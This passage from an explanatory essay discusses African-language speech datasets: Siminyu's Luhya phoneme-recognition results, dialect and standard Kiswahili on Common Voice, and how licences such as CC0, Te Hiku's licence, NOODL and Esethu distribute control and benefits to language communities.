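An earlier experiment by Siminyu gives some idea of how useful a small dialect subset could be. *Phoneme Recognition through Fine Tuning of Phonetic Representations* (Siminyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers Bukusu and Saamia, two of about 25 related varieties that make up Luhya, in western Kenya and eastern Uganda. The Bukusu are the largest Luhya community in Kenya, with more than a million people, while the Saamia community has over 360,000 across the two countries.

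The researchers started from Allosaurus, a recogniser already trained on many languages. Its encoder, the part that processes the audio, gives a score to every sound on a list shared by all languages. A second layer turns these sounds, called phones, into the phonemes of a particular language, the sounds that distinguish one word from another in it. The score of phoneme *j* is

g_j = max over k of (w_jk × h_k)

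where h_k is the score of phone *k*. The weight w_jk starts at 1 if the phone is one of the ways to pronounce that phoneme and at 0 if it isn't, and training then adjusts it. Because the list of phones is shared, Allosaurus can attempt a language for which it has had no training data. For the new languages, the researchers fine-tuned the encoder directly on phones, with small adjustments so that it would not lose what it had already learned.

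The Bukusu data came from 3.7 hours of recordings made for an unpublished dictionary by Michael Marlo, a co-author of the paper. The Saamia data was 18.2 hours of people reading the New Testament. The researchers also tested East Tusom, an endangered language spoken mostly in India, with 55 minutes of audio. The table gives phone error rates, which work like word error rates but count sounds instead of words.

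| System | Bukusu | Saamia | East Tusom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allosaurus as it was | 72.8% | 63.7% | 67.5% |
| Limited to the language's own sounds | 52.5% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 100 utterances | 41.2% | 15.5% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 utterances | 17.3% | 11.7% | 34.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all training data | 5.2% | 9.2% | 33.1% |

The results in the second row required no recordings, only a linguist's list of the sounds in each language. A hundred utterances then helped Saamia far more than Bukusu, probably because the Saamia utterances are sentences and the Bukusu ones are single words. Based on average lengths, a hundred utterances total about 11 minutes in Saamia and two minutes in Bukusu. Many of the corrections were to long vowels that the original system had written as short.

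The best Bukusu figure probably overstates how well the system works. Most of the dictionary recordings contain the same word two or more times, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept all repetitions of a word in the same set, either training or test, as Siminyu later did with Kiswahili sentences. The system also recognised only sounds, which a usable one would have to turn into words, and it ignored tone, which Luhya languages use. Still, the Saamia result is encouraging for the Kiswahili subsets, because a quarter of an hour of speech can make a large difference if a system has first learned from other languages.

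### Dialects, the standard and smaller languages

To collect even that much dialect speech on Common Voice, someone first had to write prompts in the dialect. Native speakers found this unnatural, Siminyu said in Linz, because they had been taught to write in the standard variety. Prompts that feel odd to their writers may not reflect how people talk. Common Voice now also collects spontaneous speech, which people record before anyone writes it down. That should suit dialects better, though transcribers still have to decide how to spell the words.

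One of the best arguments for a standard language is that it has an agreed spelling. Common Voice's reviewers can check a sentence only if they agree on what counts as correct. Luhya has no agreed spelling. Rival missionaries introduced competing spellings, later attempts at a standard only partly succeeded, and the researchers had to work with linguists on rules for turning written Saamia into sounds. Standard Kiswahili has dictionaries, university departments and language councils in Kenya and Tanzania. Whatever its origins, East Africans also adopted it as their own after independence. Tanzanian schools teach in it, and Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, promoted it because he thought it could unite Africans as it had united Tanzanians.

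Nanjala Nyabola, a digital rights advocate who spoke at the same event as Siminyu in 2022, described Kiswahili as the language most Kenyans use across ethnic and regional lines. She had brought together Kiswahili professors from Kenya and Tanzania to agree on Kiswahili terms for words such as "algorithm" (*algoridhimu*) and "surveillance" (*udokezi*), which is much easier in a language with established institutions. People still asked her why she hadn't used another dialect, or Sheng, the popular mixed speech that the Kenyan state doesn't recognise.

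Siminyu doesn't propose abandoning the standard variety. Most of the Common Voice text is in it, and her team always intended the dialect subsets to be much smaller. This seems like the right compromise for a shared dataset, but it protects dialect speakers only if someone runs the tests. The Mozilla Foundation's *Creating Community Driven Datasets* (2023), written with the German development agency GIZ, warns that decisions about which variants to include can be very sensitive.

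On Practical AI, she described a larger worry, that Kiswahili could draw research, funding and development away from other African languages, as Western languages have done to all of them. Parents might start to push Kiswahili for the sake of their children's careers, as many now push English. But she also thinks Kiswahili could help build datasets for the smaller languages around it. People who speak both could translate the Common Voice sentences into their own language, producing paired text for a translation system and sentences to read aloud for a speech dataset.

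*Harnessing Transfer Learning from Swahili* (2024) describes another way to reuse the data, for the related dialects of the Comoros islands. The researchers compared words in the Kiswahili sentences with Comorian words by counting the letter changes needed to turn one into the other. They kept the four hours of recordings in which at least 80% of the words had a close match. The recordings are still in Kiswahili, so they can't replace Comorian speech, but they give a speech recogniser a closer starting point than English would.

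The project was short of computing power as well as data. The researchers had one graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory, so they could use only small versions of Whisper and their translation model. As the leading models get larger, groups like this one will be able to adapt fewer of them unless developers keep releasing small versions.

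## Deciding who controls the data and who benefits

Unequal computing power is also behind Siminyu's views on who should control a dataset once people have made it. She set out her argument around the start of 2022 on Practical AI, and again that March at the event whose transcript Magallanes Blanco and colleagues published. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers and junior researchers do the slow work of making a dataset.
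2. If they release it openly, whoever has the most money, computers and skills can use it first. Even in research, the people who made the data often miss out on the quickest and most interesting papers.
3. The better-resourced groups build tools and sell them back to the speakers. If someone builds something harmful instead, the speakers are the ones it harms.
4. Speakers should therefore choose the terms of use, share in any returns and be able to refuse.

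On the podcast, Siminyu suggested some terms a community might choose. It could allow academic use and forbid commercial use. It could keep the dataset out of use until its own members can build with it. Or, if it has perhaps 100,000 speakers and nobody cared about the language before, it could reserve control over everything anyone makes from the data. She didn't say which was best. If a community waits, its speakers go without tools until it has its own developers. Siminyu said that Masakhane had a good path into research careers and that she wanted an equally strong one for people starting companies.

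In March, Siminyu said that owning data could mean a share of the profits, or a say in which applications developers build. She also wanted people to have the right to opt out, saying that not everyone has to live in a world run by AI. Another speaker, Sabelo Mhlambi, mentioned one harmful application, surveillance, which gets easier as companies learn more about a language.

Some of Siminyu's proposals don't need a licence. She asked researchers with funding for a dataset to hire native speakers who are also junior researchers, and to involve them in the analysis rather than take the recordings back to a distant laboratory.

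The first two steps of the argument are fairly well supported, but there is less evidence that companies sell the results back to the speakers. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, illustrate such a sale with a story. Four African researchers make a dataset covering 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that rights holders use to give up all their rights. A large technology company then uses the dataset to build a translation tool that local schools can't afford. Okorie and Omino drew on years of conversations with African developers, so the story is good evidence of what people fear, but it doesn't document an actual sale.

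### The Māori and Lesan cases

Siminyu's main example of a community that kept control of its data is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand. In 2022 she said that Māori speakers had collected audio to preserve their language, and that technology companies became more interested as the collection grew. In Linz, according to O' Nascimento, she said that Te Hiku had refused to give the companies its data and had trained its own members in NLP so that they could eventually build the tools themselves.

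Te Hiku also wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. By default, nobody may use the data without permission, and the Māori guardians can veto any use, according to the comparison of licences in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025). This licence comes closest to providing the power to refuse that Siminyu wants.

Te Hiku's licence did not keep Māori out of commercial models. According to O' Nascimento, Siminyu said that the language later appeared in OpenAI's Whisper without credit to the community or a clear account of where the data came from. That doesn't show that OpenAI used Te Hiku's recordings, since other Māori speech is available online. If the company used other recordings, the licence worked as written but still couldn't stop an outside firm from building a Māori recogniser, because it controls only a particular dataset and not the whole language,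 which is Siminyu's concern.

Her other case is Lesan, a startup that works on Ethiopian languages. According to the same account, Meta used Lesan's benchmark in its translation project, No Language Left Behind, without citing it. Investors then wrongly assumed that Meta had solved the problem, and Lesan lost funding. O' Nascimento's account doesn't include a response from Meta or OpenAI.

If the account is right, Meta owed Lesan a citation, and a licence requiring attribution would have given the startup grounds to demand one. But the investors left because they thought a much larger company had got there first, and they could have thought so even if Meta had cited Lesan. The case is better evidence that large companies can crowd out small ones than that they profit from other people's data.

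### Common Voice and CC0

Siminyu spent her Mozilla fellowship building a dataset for Common Voice, which releases its recordings under CC0. A company can therefore put them into a product without paying, asking permission or giving credit, which are uses she worries about. On Practical AI she recommended the platform to language communities because they wouldn't have to find their own recording tools and storage. She also urged them to think about licensing, but a community using Common Voice at the time could not have set any of the terms she suggested, because CC0 ruled them out.

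Her position is easier to defend for Kiswahili than for a small language. Kiswahili has many speakers and already attracts outside interest, while her example of full control was a language that nobody else had cared about. CC0 has helped small groups too, since researchers working on Comorian dialects could reuse the Kiswahili recordings without asking anyone. Siminyu said in March 2022 that a public dataset would not automatically benefit Kiswahili speakers, though she was talking about the language's history and dialects, not licences.

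The tension remains in her current role at Masakhane, because the LINGUA Africa grants backed by its hub require an open licence. Funders often insist on CC0 in particular, according to *noodl*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation (Tarkowski, 2026). Developers who depend on grants may therefore have little choice of licence, whatever the speakers prefer.

Mozilla has since begun to offer alternatives. Maseno University, in western Kenya, describes a pilot in which the Mozilla Foundation chose speakers of Dholuo, also called Luo, to help create a community-centred licence for Common Voice. Mozilla also runs the Data Collective, a site where an organisation can share a dataset and keep ownership of it. Licence terms on the site now vary, even within one language. Common Voice's September 2025 release lists 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, of which volunteers had validated 30. *DhoNam*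 (2025), from the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, offers another 51 hours on the same site under a community licence.

More choice also means terms can contradict each other. Digital Divide Data's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026) offers 70 hours of Luhya speech under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse and share a work, even for profit, if they give credit. But the dataset's page also limits the data to research and forbids redistribution without written permission. A startup that wanted to use the recordings would have to ask which terms apply.

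Keeping ownership of data doesn't always bring control over it, either. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces a collection of African speech in which the African partners keep ownership of what they recorded. But the whole collection has an open licence, so the partners appear to have little say over who uses it. Siminyu uses "ownership" to mean much more control than this.

### NOODL and Esethu

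According to O' Nascimento, Siminyu also presented a licence in Linz that would let communities share data while protecting it from large corporations. He credits the Data Science Law Lab in Pretoria and Strathmore University's intellectual property centre (CIPIT), which drafted the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL. CIPIT's *NOODL* dates its launch to 6 September 2024, at the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar. The South African company Lelapa AI and its partners later wrote another licence, Esethu, using NOODL as one of their models. Siminyu did not co-write Esethu.

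Both licences treat users differently depending on who they are, but they draw the line in different places.

| | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Free research use | In countries that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income | Everywhere |
| Free commercial use | In the same countries, perhaps with limits on where users may sell | For businesses with headquarters in Africa or mostly African owners |
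| Who must give something back | Users in high-income countries, before they use the data | Other businesses |
| What they give | Money, computing access, training or joint work, as the dataset's provider decides | A licence fee |
| Where the money goes | The licence doesn't specify | Into new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages |
| Modified datasets | Users must share them under the same or a similar licence | The same licence for non-commercial use; negotiated terms for commercial use |

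A German university would therefore owe something under NOODL but nothing under Esethu, while an Indian company would pay only under Esethu. Tarkowski points out that Chinese companies also get NOODL's easier terms, although some are among the world's largest AI developers. Lelapa AI's researchers argued for treating Africa separately from the rest of the world because power is unequal among developing countries too.

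Accounts of NOODL differ on commercial use. Okorie and Omino, who designed it, write that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data, but only outside those countries. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* gives the same rule. Tarkowski says that the legal text has no general restriction on commercial use and relies on benefit-sharing by users in rich countries. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a limit on where people can sell isn't a general ban, but a developer would find it hard to plan a business without knowing which is right.

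CIPIT also explains that users who break the licence's terms lose their rights automatically but regain them if they correct the breach within 30 days. If a country becomes too rich to qualify, its users have five years to adjust. For users who comply, the licence is irrevocable. NOODL therefore gives a community some of the returns Siminyu wants but no clear way to refuse a particular application or to withdraw the data later.

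Esethu gives speakers even less control. Rajab and colleagues say ownership stays with the native-speaking community, but contributors to the first dataset assigned their recordings irrevocably to its creators. The contributors received a market rate for their work and can use South African privacy law to ask for corrections or limits on use. The dataset's co-owners make the decisions about commercial use.

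That first dataset has ten hours of isiXhosa speech. Eight people, four women and four men, read aloud from a South African government magazine. The researchers used four of the speakers' recordings to fine-tune a speech model from Meta, which reduced its word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech by two other people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The result shows that the recordings are useful, but not whether the licence can raise money.

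Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from ten hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the first dataset cost and grows by 20% each quarter, which would bring in about 16% of the original cost over the year. To pay for the other 883 hours with that revenue, each new hour would have to cost about 1/550 as much as each of the first ten. The projection therefore looks far too optimistic, and they report no actual income from licences.

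NOODL has also had little use. By April 2026, Tarkowski had counted one dataset that used it, DhoNam. Its 59 speakers recorded it in October and November 2025, after community representatives had attended workshops about licences and chosen NOODL.

### One dataset, two users

Suppose a startup in Nairobi and a large American firm both want to build a speech recogniser with DhoNam. Going by the results for Kinyarwanda, the dataset's 51 hours of speech might be enough to fine-tune a useful one.

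Under CC0, both companies could download the dataset on the same day and neither would owe anything. The startup would still have to find computers and customers, while the American firm could add Dholuo to a product it already sells, perhaps within months. If the firm charged a high price, speakers would be paying for something they had helped to make, as Siminyu fears. But it might charge nothing, or release the model for others to adapt. Speakers would then have a working tool sooner than the startup could have provided one, and the startup might lose its market.

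Under NOODL, the startup could use the recordings for free, but would have to credit the contributors and share any modified dataset on similar terms. If Okorie and Omino's account of the commercial rule is right, the startup couldn't sell its recogniser in Kenya. That would be a serious problem, because almost all of the four to five million Dholuo speakers live in Kenya and Tanzania. On Tarkowski's reading, it could probably sell the recogniser in Kenya.

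The American firm would first have to agree with the Maseno centre on what to give in return. Okorie and Omino don't make clear whether the firm could then sell in Kenya. If it could, NOODL would let a foreign firm sell in a market that was closed to a local one. If it couldn't, nobody could sell a recogniser made from DhoNam to most of the people who speak Dholuo. Either result would defeat much of the licence's purpose, so the drafters should clarify this rule before more communities adopt the licence.

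The dataset's own page makes the obligation sound weaker by saying that users in developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that support things like Dholuo learning tools, scholarships and local jobs. A company could easily read this as voluntary, although the licence requires the benefit before any use. The page also forbids anyone from sharing the recordings, but NOODL allows sharing within developing countries. It bans models that imitate the speakers, yet its intended uses include training for text-to-speech, which produces artificial voices.

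The American firm could also avoid the negotiation by using the 30 validated hours of Dholuo on Common Voice and the Dholuo recordings in Google's collection, both of which are open. The Maseno centre can ask for a substantial benefit only if DhoNam has something the free recordings lack, such as a dialect label for each of its 59 speakers.

### Objections to community licences

When NOODL's designers began to argue for a new licence, some advocates of openness objected that it would enclose a shared resource. Negotiation takes time, and a foreign researcher with no money to offer may choose another language. Licences can also be incompatible. One Masakhane project released its text and speech datasets under a Creative Commons licence that requires any adaptation to carry the same terms. NOODL has a similar requirement for its own terms, so a developer who merged data from both probably couldn't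 publish the result.

Tarkowski replies that the extra effort is deliberate, because a company that has to contact the speakers can no longer treat them as an invisible source of raw material. Restrictions can also lead people to share data they would otherwise keep to themselves. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations, but didn't release them because no licence existed that would benefit the people who had made them. A restrictive licence is more open than no release at all. For a community that is happy to share, though, the loss of users could easily outweigh the benefits it receives.

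Enforcement is harder because a trained speech model doesn't contain a list of its recordings, and a Dholuo recogniser trained partly on DhoNam may behave much like one trained on open data. Okorie and Omino accept that owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone take them to court. They want governments to set standards for how AI developers use other people's data. Hosting sites can help by recording who asks for access, and the legal fund recommended in Siminyu's interview study would make it easier to sue. For now, NOODL and Esethu mainly restrain companies that are careful about their legal obligations. Companies that scrape the web without asking, a practice Siminyu also criticises, are the least likely to comply.

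It is also unclear who should decide for a language. In IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystmes* (2025), a transcript of an Internet Governance Forum session, Omino distinguishes the language community, which has preserved the language, from the data community, which compiles the datasets. She thinks the language community should receive the benefits and be consulted before anyone seeks individuals' consent. Communities had told her they wanted something lasting that everyone could use, which royalties don't quite provide. At the same session, Deshni Govender of the German development programme FAIR Forward pointed out that exploitation also happens within African countries, so a rule based on nationality won't cover all of it.

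Maseno let community representatives choose the terms for one dataset. That seems reasonable for sharing benefits among the people who made the dataset. It is less convincing as a way to approve risky applications, because a harmful Dholuo product could affect millions of people who had no part in the decision.

An audience member at the March 2022 event asked what should happen when a large community has conflicting views. Mhlambi said he tried to follow values that the society already accepts, and Nick Couldry, another panellist, said decisions should be made much closer to the communities. Neither explained how to settle a disagreement. The problem would be harder for Kiswahili, which is spoken in at least 11 countries, than for the language with 100,000 speakers in Siminyu's example. Someone would have to decide how much say to give the coastal communities, who spoke Kiswahili first,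 and how much to give the many people inland who learned it at school.
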